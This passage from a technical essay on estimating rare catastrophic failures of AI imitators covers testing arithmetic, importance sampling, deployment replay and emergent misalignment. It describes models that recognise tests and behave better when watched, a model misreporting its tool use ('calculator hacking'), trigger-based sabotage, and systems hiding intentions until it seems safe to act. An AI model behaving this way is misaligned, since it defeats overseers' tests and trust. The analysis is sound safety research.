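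All of these figures depend on how situations are sorted into kinds. If every slightly different pressure reading counts as a new kind, nearly every recording is unique and the estimate is close to 100%. If all pressure spikes count as one kind, the estimate may be close to zero, even though slow and fast spikes require different levers. The right kinds group only situations in which the imitator reliably does the same thing as the demonstrator, and these are hard to identify before deployment.

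### Invalid outputs and false statements

Generative models have the same problem in a milder form. In *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (2018), Hanneke, Kalai and colleagues observe that a model fitted to maximize the likelihood of its training data may produce nonsense if it can't represent the true distribution. Their learner gets random examples of good outputs and can query an oracle about whether a particular output is clearly invalid. It has to fit the good examples as well as possible while almost never producing anything the oracle would reject.

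A learner can need exponentially many questions to do this if it must choose its final model from a fixed family, but only polynomially many if it may build a model outside the family. So explicit negative examples make the problem tractable, at least in the number of questions. For disasters, that number can still be large. By the rule of three, checking that a finished model produces an invalid output less than once in a billion times takes about three billion clean answers from the oracle.

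Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) applies the Good–Turing estimate to false statements by language models. It considers arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that a model can't infer from the rest of its training text. A calibrated model, as the paper defines it, produces each sort of statement about as often as the training text warrants. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is that about a fifth of new statements about birthdays concern people whose birthdays the text never gives. A calibrated model makes such statements equally often, but it has to guess the date and is nearly always wrong. Its rate of false statements is therefore close to the fraction of facts that it saw exactly once, even when the training text has no errors.

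*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), ties false statements to a classification problem. Take a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Use the language model as a classifier, by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above one divided by the number of possible errors. Then

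$$\text{rate of generated errors}\;\ge\;2\times\text{misclassification rate}-\frac{\text{number of valid statements}}{\text{number of errors}}-\text{calibration gap}$$

A model that can't tell valid statements from invalid ones can't reliably produce valid ones. The calibration gap is the difference between the probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the statements above the threshold. A birthday has one valid date and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio of valid to wrong dates is about 0.003. A calibrated model that misclassifies 10% of the items must therefore produce errors nearly 20% of the time.

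This carries over to catastrophes only in part. Flawless recordings don't guarantee flawless behaviour, and kinds of situation that appear only once in the data suggest that others are missing from it. But the inequality depends on wrong answers greatly outnumbering right ones, and on the control panel 49 switches are harmless and one is lethal. The fraction in the formula is then 49, which makes the right-hand side negative and the bound vacuous. An imitator that pressed switches at random in an unfamiliar situation would usually do no harm, whereas a model that guesses birthdays at random is nearly always wrong. An imitator can also decline to act, which is often the safe choice in a plant, while a calibrated model in Kalai and Vempala's sense must keep making statements about strangers' birthdays.

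Kalai and Vempala note that their argument gives no statistical reason for errors about systematic facts, such as arithmetic, which a model can derive from general rules. Prohibitions divide in a similar way. A system that has read thousands of warnings about losing coolant has good reason to leave a switch marked "coolant dump" alone, even if it has no recording of that panel. But it can't work out from its reading which of two unmarked levers vents the tank, so the 1/n floor applies in full to prohibitions of that kind.

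## Test the imitator for rare failures

A developer can also put an upper bound on p without any theorem, by running the imitator and counting its catastrophes. By the rule of three, n episodes without a catastrophe give an upper bound of 3/n, so showing that p is below 10⁻⁹ takes about three billion such episodes.

With C = 100, n recordings give a limit of at least 200/n, so clean test episodes give the same limit as about 67 times as many recordings. A tester needs 13 million clean episodes to reach the limit of 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ that took a billion recordings. Testing also doesn't require realizability or a count of candidate policies.

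| Aim for a fleet that runs a billion episodes a year | Required p | Clean test episodes |
|---|---|---|
| At most ten catastrophes a year on average | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |
| At most one a year on average | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |
| At most a 1% chance of any catastrophe in a year | 10⁻¹¹ | 300 billion |

If one catastrophe occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. In practice the developer will then repair the imitator, and the repaired imitator is a new system whose episode count starts from zero. Testing many candidates and releasing whichever passes also weakens the result. An imitator with p = 10⁻⁹ has a 5% chance of completing three billion episodes without a catastrophe, but if a developer tests ten such imitators, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

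The test also needs a judge to recognise each catastrophe. If the judge detects only half of them, the test needs twice as many episodes, and no number of episodes will reveal a kind of catastrophe that the judge never recognises. False alarms are a smaller problem because human reviewers can check them. A judge that wrongly flags one safe episode in a million would send them about 3,000 episodes from a test of three billion.

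### The 1993 argument about aircraft software

Engineers who certify aircraft software have long faced the same arithmetic, because their usual target for a failure that could bring down an airliner is 10⁻⁹ per flying hour. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that testing cannot show such a rate. Three billion hours of testing would take 342,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000. They also rejected having several teams write separate versions of the program that vote, because the calculated reliability depends on the versions failing independently, and confirming that would take an equally infeasible amount of testing.

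Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, made the argument in Bayesian terms. Someone who starts out ignorant of the failure rate and then watches a system work for a while should give it only about an even chance of working for that long again. In episodes, with a uniform prior on p,

$$\Pr(\text{next }m\text{ clean}\mid n\text{ clean})=\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

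After a million clean episodes, the chance that the fleet's next billion are all clean is 0.1%. Raising that chance to 99% would take 99 billion clean episodes.

Better prior evidence improves these odds, but a test of ordinary size adds little to it. Suppose a developer believes there is a 90% chance that training produced a perfect imitator, with p = 10⁻⁹, and a 10% chance that it left a flaw. A million clean episodes practically rule out a flaw that causes a catastrophe in 1% of episodes. If the flaw causes one catastrophe per million episodes, the test lowers the probability that it exists from 10% to 3.9%. If it causes one per hundred million, the test leaves a 9.9% chance that the flaw exists and the fleet would cause about ten catastrophes a year. Littlewood and Strigini considered possible sources of a strong prior, including experience with similar products, the quality of the development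 process and formal proof, and doubted that any of them could support a claim near 10⁻⁹ for complex software.

Part of the 1993 argument no longer holds for AI systems, because a developer can run thousands of copies of an imitator at once, while an aircraft computer flies in real time. At the rate Google's API now processes tokens, three billion episodes of 1,000 tokens would take about an hour and a half. The harder problem is making the test episodes resemble deployment. A developer can't test the technician's imitator on a real plant, because the test would cause the disasters it was meant to prevent, and a simulated plant leaves out whatever its designers didn't think of.

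### Importance sampling in twenty episodes

Plain sampling is also inefficient for *measuring* a tiny p. A typical error of 10% requires about a hundred observed catastrophes, or about 10¹¹ episodes when p = 10⁻⁹. *Importance sampling* needs far fewer episodes. The tester draws them from a modified model that fails much more often, then weights each failure to correct for the modification.

Suppose the imitator can cause a coolant disaster in two moves. It opens a maintenance menu with probability 1/1,000 and then selects "dump" with probability 1/10,000, so the probability of a disaster, p, is 10⁻⁷.

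1. Modify the imitator so that it makes each of the two moves with probability 1/2. A quarter of its episodes now end in disaster.
2. Run the modified imitator, say for 20 episodes, and suppose that five end in disaster.
3. Weight each disaster by how much less likely it is under the original imitator. The ratios for the two moves are 0.001/0.5 and 0.0001/0.5, and their product is 4 × 10⁻⁷.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of episodes. Five weights of 4 × 10⁻⁷ divided by 20 give 10⁻⁷, the correct answer.

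In general, with M for the modified model and n sampled trajectories τᵢ,

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{\tau_i\ \text{catastrophic}}\frac{I(\tau_i)}{M(\tau_i)}$$

With 400 episodes the typical error would be about 9%, and plain sampling would need 1.3 billion episodes to do as well. (With a single route to disaster, the tester could simply multiply the two probabilities. Sampling is useful when there are too many routes to list.)

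Now suppose that in one episode in a million the imitator also misreads a gauge and dumps the coolant from the main panel, so the true p is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. The tester hasn't thought of this route, and the modified model takes it no more often than the original. In 400 episodes with the modified model, the tester sees about 100 disasters, all through the menu and all with the same weight. Nothing in the data looks wrong, but the tester's estimate of 10⁻⁷ is eleven times too low.

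The misread gauge turns up in about one test out of 2,500. Its weight is about 1, and the estimate jumps to roughly 0.25%. The method is unbiased, meaning that its average estimate over many tests is exactly right. But a developer normally runs one test, and nearly every test underestimates the risk.

A tester can guard against forgotten routes by drawing one episode in ten from the original imitator, which keeps every weight at or below 10. But only those plain episodes are certain to include a forgotten route at its true frequency, so ruling out any such route above 10⁻⁹ takes 30 billion episodes in all, ten times as many as plain sampling. To get a certificate with fewer episodes, the tester would have to prove that every catastrophic trajectory, including those on routes nobody has found, has a weight of at most some number W. Adding up the trajectories would then give p ≤ W without any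 sampling. Such a proof would be a likelihood-ratio bound on the imitator relative to the modified model.

### Harmful answers from steered models

Angell and colleagues' study of harmful answers mainly aims to reduce the computation such measurements need. When they went from one answer per request to 10,000, the share of requests that received a harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4, and from 16.6% to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B. Small samples can also give the wrong ranking of models. Qwen2.5-7B answered more requests harmfully than Llama-3.1-8B until about 1,000 answers per request, when the order reversed.

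Angell and colleagues built the modified model with activation steering. They averaged a model's internal activations over harmful examples and over harmless ones, took the difference, and added a multiple of it to the activations as the model wrote. To keep the importance weights from varying wildly, they then moved the steered model back towards the original by blending the two models' probabilities at each token and switching to the original model after the first few tokens. They chose the settings with an automatic search on a tenth of the requests.

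With 1,000 steered answers per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain answers. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴. At that probability, though, 10,000 plain answers contain one harmful answer on average, so the reference values are rough. The comparison also left out requests whose plain answers included no harmful ones. The comparison is therefore good evidence for the method at 10⁻³, weaker evidence at 10⁻⁴, and no evidence below that.

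Some of the estimates are far below that. Phi-4 had an estimated probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² of answering harmfully when given a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. Another model then reworded the request in 25 ways without trying to trick Phi-4, and the estimate for one rewording was 1.5 × 10⁻³, about 300 million times higher. Even a perfect estimate for one request is therefore a poor guide to p, which averages over everything the imitator will encounter.

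The method also requires access to the model's internals, some examples of the harmful behaviour, and a judge, which in these experiments was another model. Getting the examples is the main obstacle when nobody has seen the catastrophe.

### Events at one in a billion

Yang and colleagues avoid the need for examples by retraining the model instead of steering it. Training rewards a "surrogate", a signal that rises as the model gets closer to the event, even if the event never happens. If the event is that a particular word appears in a text, the surrogate is the log probability the model gives that word, averaged over steps. A penalty on the reverse KL from the modified model to the original discourages unnatural ways of producing the event, and its strength adjusts automatically during training.

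The experiments tested 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion), using texts of 10 to 50 tokens. Most of the events were the appearance of a chosen word, because their true probabilities can be computed accurately. At every step of an ordinary run, the model assigns a probability to the word coming next. Adding up these probabilities until the word appears, then averaging over runs, gives the event's probability even if the word never appears.

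For 50-token texts and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, about 1,100 samples from the retrained model were enough to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the truth. Plain sampling needed about 92 million. Retraining used another 38,400 texts, but even counting those, the method used less than 1/800 of the compute. With only 128 samples after training, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 15 for events as rare as 10⁻⁹. An alternative method that repeatedly mutates texts and keeps the promising ones found no events rarer than about 10⁻⁵.

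More complicated events were harder to estimate. When three given words had to appear in any order, the largest saving in compute, counting training, fell to a factor of 11. For the more common combinations, plain sampling took less compute. The saving was also generally smaller on Gemma-2 than on GPT-2.

These are the strongest results so far, because they reach 10⁻⁹ and can be checked there. But a word in a 50-token text is very different from a disaster in a 1,000-step episode, and the word has an obvious surrogate. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding the delete command, which any such disaster must include. A surrogate that also rises in harmless cases only wastes samples, but one that misses some ways the disaster can happen is much worse, because training may make those ways less common than in the original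 model.

The penalty doesn't fix this, because reverse KL averages over what the modified model does, so a route that the model has almost abandoned contributes almost nothing. Yang and colleagues state that a tester can't use the observed weights to certify that the samples cover unobserved routes. A small spread of weights is reassuring only about the failures the tester found.

### Reaching a disaster in stages

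Some disasters have a natural scale of severity, such as the pressure in a tank. A tester can then break the rare event into stages. *Sequential simulation* starts with ordinary episodes, keeps the most dangerous tenth, and generates variations on these that stay at least as dangerous. It then keeps the most dangerous tenth of the variations and repeats the process until the disaster appears. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives the identity behind this approach. If L₁, L₂ and so on are rising levels of danger, and the last one, L_K, is the disaster itself, then

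$$p=\Pr(L_1)\,\Pr(L_2\mid L_1)\cdots\Pr(L_K\mid L_{K-1})$$

If each of nine levels keeps a tenth of the episodes, the fractions multiply to 10⁻⁹. The first level uses 1,000 episodes and each of the other eight uses 900 new ones, for a total of 8,200 episodes instead of billions.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) applies a related idea to text that a model is still writing. The method copies promising unfinished texts and drops others, and each surviving text carries a share of the total probability. The paper proves that neither the copying nor the writing changes the expected estimate. As with importance sampling, most individual runs can still give estimates that are far too low, even though the average is correct.

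*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies the staged method to models whose internals the tester can't see. The tester varies the prompt and, for most of the models, fixes the response to each prompt by always taking the most likely token. Each prompt comes from 200 random numbers, which a fixed procedure turns into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a separate language model, used only for its vocabulary. A small change to the numbers gives a nearby prompt, so the tester can move gradually towards prompts with worse responses.

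They measured two failures: responses of at least 20,000 tokens and responses that are almost entirely repetition. With prompts built from the vocabulary of Qwen3-0.6B, the estimated probability of an overlong response ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning among the ten models with downloadable weights. It was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort. The Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimate took 3,700 queries over four levels. In four cases where plain sampling was feasible, the average estimate from five runs fell within its 95% interval.

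Eshra and colleagues found that swapping the surrogate could change an estimate by a factor of up to a hundred, because it changed which prompts came up. They call their results controlled reference measures rather than estimates of how often users would see the failures, and they claim accuracy only in the range they checked against plain sampling. The rarest event in the study had an estimated probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴.

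This method suits response length because a response must pass 5,000 tokens to reach 20,000, so its progress can be measured. Sudden sabotage may have no such intermediate stage. If an imitator works normally until it meets a particular code word, all 1,000 first-level episodes look equally safe, and picking the "most dangerous" tenth is a random choice. Yang and colleagues point out that the ideal danger score is the probability that disaster will eventually follow. At the start of an episode that score equals p, so calculating it is as hard as the original problem.

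### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast rare failures from small tests without sampling them at all. They start from the *elicitation probability* of each query, which is the probability that the model responds to it with a given harmful behaviour. In a larger set of queries, the worst one is usually worse. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and the like, suggests how fast the worst should grow. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, their forecast assumes that for large n

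$$-\ln Q(n)=c\,n^{-k}$$

They fit c and k to the ten worst queries in the test.

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁶. As n in "one query in n" grew tenfold, the size of the exponent shrank by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase, one query in 10,000 will have a probability above 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 0.003%, and one in a billion will have a probability above 8.5%. So test results can lead to a forecast of serious trouble for a fleet even if no tested query had more than a tiny chance of causing harm. But the forecast is sensitive to the fit. If the exponent shrank by only a tenth with each tenfold increase after n = 1,000, the value for one query in a billion would be 0.065%.

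Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tried them on two Claude models and the corresponding base models. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the queries to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

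Most of the experiments measured the probability that the model would write one fixed harmful sentence, or a revealing keyword from it, because this takes little compute. Angell and colleagues replaced this proxy with estimates of the probability of any harmful answer. Using 30% of 7,725 reworded requests, they closely predicted how likely the rest were to include a request above a given level of risk.

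The forecast assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same source, and that the worst future queries will continue the trend of the worst so far. Jones and colleagues report success over gaps of up to three orders of magnitude, so a million test queries might support a forecast for a billion, but a thousand would not. The trend also describes only one kind of failure that gradually gets worse. If one query in ten million always triggers a hidden flaw, the ten worst of a thousand ordinary queries will contain no sign of it, and the forecast will be too low even if the curve fits well.

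### Rehearsing the deployment

Invented test situations don't occur in the same proportions as real ones, and the system may recognize that it is being tested. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used real conversations instead. At OpenAI, they took de-identified conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used the fraction of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release, and could then check the forecast.

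They did this for four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. The forecast and actual rates had a 0.91 correlation on a logarithmic scale and were generally within a factor of two to five of each other. In the categories that OpenAI's existing tests also covered, when a rate changed by at least half between models, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the existing tests.

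The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues traced most of the error to differences between the replay software and the live product. Without those differences, the largest remaining error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging, but calculator hacking is common compared with the failure in this report's example, and a fault in the simulation still made the forecast miss most cases.

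Replaying conversations did make tests harder to recognise. When GPT-5.2 judged whether transcripts came from tests, it flagged 98.9% to 100% of those from conventional tests and 5.4% of real conversations. Its verdicts on replayed conversations were close to those on real ones. Recognisable tests are also a problem for imitators of people, because people behave better when someone is watching. Even a perfect imitator could pass such a test and do worse in deployment.

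Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a million replays would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations. The chance of seeing at least one is 9.5%. They suggest oversampling the riskier conversations and correcting for the oversampling. This is importance sampling over situations, and it has the same danger of missing a kind of situation. They add that old conversations may not elicit failures that depend on a new model's new abilities.

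Agents raise a further difficulty, because a replay of their work must also reproduce the effects of their actions. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools in about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions, with access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool responses. A judge trying to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without these aids. A simulation that is almost undetectable is good for estimating common failures, but it can still be wrong about the one response in a million that would lead an agent to do something terrible.

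### Estimating a failure that nobody has found

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes calculating the probability of a catastrophic action from the network's structure, without running the network on an input that makes it fail. Suppose an automatic detector flags an action as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling.

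The problem is the assumption that the features are independent. If a single plan switches on all 20 features, and the network adopts that plan on one input in 10,000, each feature can still be active on one input in a hundred, but the probability of catastrophe is at least 10⁻⁴. The five copies of an imitator on one shift could not be treated as independent either.

One version of the proposal approximates each layer's activations with a bell curve and uses it to calculate the next layer's curve. The center considers this approach fundamentally flawed, partly because it discards information about how the layers are related. Imagine a network that computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, then computes it again and checks that the answers match. The answers always match, but a layer-by-layer calculation treats them as independent coin flips and puts the chance of a match at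 one half. When the proposal appeared, the center's methods had not outperformed importance sampling in its experiments. Calculating the exact probability is infeasible in general because the problem is at least as hard as the hardest problems in NP, which have no known efficient solution.

The center argues that rough estimates may be enough, because catastrophic actions are usually complicated. A harmless system would almost never produce one by accident, while a system that hides its intentions would produce one whenever it wrongly concluded that it was safe to act. The estimate only has to distinguish these two kinds of system. But a system might wait for an event that the testers can't reproduce, such as somebody publishing the solution to a particular cryptographic puzzle. If the distribution of test inputs gives that event no probability, even an exact calculation over that distribution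 will leave out the resulting catastrophe.

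## Judge where the imitator's errors are likely to fall

A total variation of 0.01 per episode allows an imitator rate of about 0.01 only if the whole error lands on the catastrophe. To see how much depends on that, return to the two identical plants, one run by the demonstrator and one by the imitator, with their random choices matched as closely as possible. With a total variation of ε = 0.01, the two episodes differ 1% of the time. Let f be the fraction of those differing episodes in which the imitator causes the catastrophe. In every other episode the imitator does exactly what the demonstrator does, so

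$$p\le q+f\varepsilon$$

Setting f = 1 gives the additive bound. To keep the added risk below the human rate of 10⁻⁹, f has to be below 10⁻⁷, which means that fewer than one in ten million of the imitator's departures from the demonstrator can end in catastrophe. A bound on the size of the error doesn't determine f, so any estimate of f has to come from evidence about how imitators go wrong.

### Slips that have to line up

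The hopeful argument is that many disasters require several unusual actions, and unrelated mistakes rarely produce all of them. Suppose wrecking the plant requires unlocking a cabinet, silencing an alarm, overriding the pressure limit, closing the relief valve and starting a pump. If an imitator takes each of these actions by mistake with probability 0.01, independently of the others, it takes all five with probability 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the human rate.

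That imitator is less accurate than the one in the running example, whose error is only 10⁻⁵ per step. The table gives the chance that independent mistakes at that rate accumulate anywhere in a 1,000-step episode.

| Slips that the disaster needs | Chance of at least that many in one episode |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5 | 8.2 × 10⁻¹³ |

Even these figures are too high, because the slips would have to be particular ones in a particular order. So if a disaster needs four or more unrelated slips, f is well below 10⁻⁷.

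Some evidence suggests that AI systems fail in this scattered way. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same tasks at least 30 times each, including science questions and programming jobs. They split the errors into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which changes from run to run. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, even when comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and that it is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

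But their measure compares separate runs of a task, while the calculation above needs the steps *within* a run to be independent. Suppose an imitator carries out the whole sabotage plan in one run out of 100 and behaves perfectly in the rest. If sabotage scores 1 and normal work scores 0, the average score is 0.01, so the squared bias is 0.0001 and the variance is 0.0099. By this measure 99% of the error is variance, which makes the imitator look like a hot mess, although its five sabotage moves always occur together.

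### How one wrong move makes the next likelier

The probability of the whole plan is a product of five factors:

$$\Pr(\text{all five})=a_1\,a_2\,a_3\,a_4\,a_5$$

Each factor is the probability of a move given that the earlier moves have happened. An imitation guarantee limits a₁, because the demonstrator often reaches situations in which the first move is available. It does very little to limit the other four, because the demonstrator almost never makes the first move, so the recordings contain almost nothing that follows it. If a₁ is 0.01 and the others are close to 1, the product is close to 0.01, far above the 10⁻¹⁰ that comes from optimistically setting all five to 0.01.

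An accurate imitator of people has a good reason to raise the later factors. Suppose one recorded episode in a billion belongs to a saboteur, who makes all five moves. In the other episodes the technicians are honest, and each makes any given move by accident with probability 10⁻⁴. Here is what a perfect predictor of these people would conclude as the moves add up:

1. After one odd move, the chance that a saboteur is at work is about one in 100,000.
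2. After two, it is 9%.
3. After three, it is 99.9%, and the predictor gives the fourth move at least that probability.

If the imitator makes the first move with probability 0.01 instead of 10⁻⁴ and predicts perfectly from then on, it completes the sabotage with probability 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the human rate. If it also adds 0.01 to the probabilities of the second and third moves, the probability of sabotage rises to 10⁻⁵, which is 100,000 times what independence would give. The imitator's errors have put it in a history that usually belongs to a saboteur, so it continues as a saboteur would.

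Both figures are still far below 0.01. Even if they fall short of the worst case, linked errors would invalidate the hopeful estimate if one in ten million of the imitator's departures were a switch to a harmful plan that it then completed.

### Switches that the recordings can't exclude

In their work on reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal Bayesian imitator can never fully dismiss such a switch. Their imitator considers every computer program that could be predicting the demonstrator, and halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. Suppose one program describes the technician correctly. A second program could make identical predictions until some event happens for the first time, such as the plant's first flood, and then follow a simple plan forever.

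If the second program is Δ bits longer, its initial weight is 2^(−Δ) times that of the first. More recordings don't change this ratio until the flood comes. The imitator must then weight the simple plan according to that ratio, even if the technician would never follow it. More data helps only as the simple events that haven't happened yet run out, and Cohen and colleagues prove that they run out extremely slowly.

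If Δ is 20 bits, the plan has about a millionth of the original's weight. At 30 bits it has about a billionth, and at 100 bits about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Thirty bits is less than four characters of ordinary text, and a program that describes both a trigger and a working plan of sabotage would normally need far more. The theorem therefore gives a lower bound on the imitator's uncertainty, but that bound may be negligible for complicated plans. Solomonoff induction, the idealized method the theorem describes, is also impossible to compute, and neural networks resemble it only loosely.

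Their experiment is closer to real systems. They used reinforcement learning to tune Mixtral, a language model, to play a teacher, with a limit on the reverse KL from the original model over a whole conversation. The tuned teacher learned to say nothing, because its reward came from the mood of the student's replies and an empty reply counted as neutral. Most of the KL came from the first few silences. Later silences added little, because the original model also assigned a high probability to a silent teacher remaining silent. Making the conversation longer without raising the limit didn't weaken the effect.

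This is direct evidence of linked errors in an imitator trained on human text, but not that they are common. The looser limit, 20 nats, is enough to make a behaviour certain even if the original model shows it only once in 500 million conversations. Cohen and colleagues accept that simply sampling from the imitator would seldom produce such behaviour.

### Language models that change character

The best evidence about switches comes from *emergent misalignment*. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a finished language model further on 6,000 examples of insecure code. It began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about unrelated subjects. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that Betley and colleagues found such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time across a set of 48. When they presented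 the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got similar results in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other topics. They found a pattern of activity inside the network that they call a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the retrained models. Some reasoning models they rewarded for wrong answers wrote about taking on a "bad boy persona" before answering.

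Nadaf found a similar structure in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful training. Blocking it during that training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and injecting it into the model without that training raised them to as much as 45.4%. If so, a single internal variable can shift behaviour on many subjects at once, which is what linked errors require. The evidence is from one model, though, and blocking the structure also erased the narrow behaviour that the training taught. The security-course comparison also didn't replicate in this model, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after the harmless framing and 1.8% to 5.2% after the harmful one.

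After a switch like this, an imitator can become much more likely to complete a harmful plan even if its moves are independent. Suppose it now makes each of the five harmful moves 20% of the time, independently. The probability that it makes all five is 0.03%, more than three million times the 10⁻¹⁰ in the hopeful calculation. However, most of the answers in these experiments were short pieces of bad advice, and recommending a crime takes less competence than carrying one out.

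Researchers disagree about whether the models take on a new character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep any character consistent. That would help the hopeful argument, because a model that can't stay in character should also find it harder to follow a plan. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models behaved badly and described themselves as misaligned, but others behaved badly while describing themselves as aligned, so asking a model about its character is a poor way to test whether that character has changed.

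For imitation learning, the source of the training data matters more than any of this. Most of these experiments used text written by another model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that human-written documents didn't reliably cause the effect, while artificial question-and-answer pairs with the same content did. Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment from human-written data only when the retrained model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. An imitator that learns from ordinary recordings of people therefore seems less likely to switch than these experiments suggest.

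Tests may miss an imitator's remaining errors. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues trained models that looked normal in general evaluations and misbehaved only when a prompt resembled the harmful training data.

Models can also drift without further training. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how close three models stayed to their usual assistant character during simulated conversations. They stayed close while helping with code and moved away when users described emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. In another experiment, a first message asked a model to play a role and a second made a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the assistant character, the more often the model complied with the request (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52).

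That link is moderate, and the conversation itself may account for much of it. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position depended mainly on the user's latest message, not on the model's position a turn earlier. So a user who goes back to asking about code may well bring the model back to its usual position. An agent that works alone for 1,000 steps gets no such message, and much of what it reads is the record of its own earlier actions.

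### Crashes per mile

Driving is a useful comparison because people and machines can both be measured per mile, and the record of human driving is very large. The US road safety regulator NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) reports 3,294 billion miles of driving in 2024. The last column applies the rule of three to the crash counts.

| Type of crash | Number in 2024 | Per mile | Clean miles needed to show the human rate |
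|---|---|---|---|
| Any that police reported | 6,180,241 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 million |
| Non-fatal injury | 1,676,700 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.9 million |
| Fatal | 36,297 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 272 million |

At these rates, a human driver runs a one-in-a-billion risk of a fatal crash about every 150 metres. Deaths slightly outnumber fatal crashes because some crashes kill several people. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives the latest figure, 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026.

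Kalra and Paddock (2016) did this arithmetic for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. They found that showing a rate of at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a death, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than twelve years to drive that far. At the 2026 death rate, the requirement rises to 294 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide the evidence before release.

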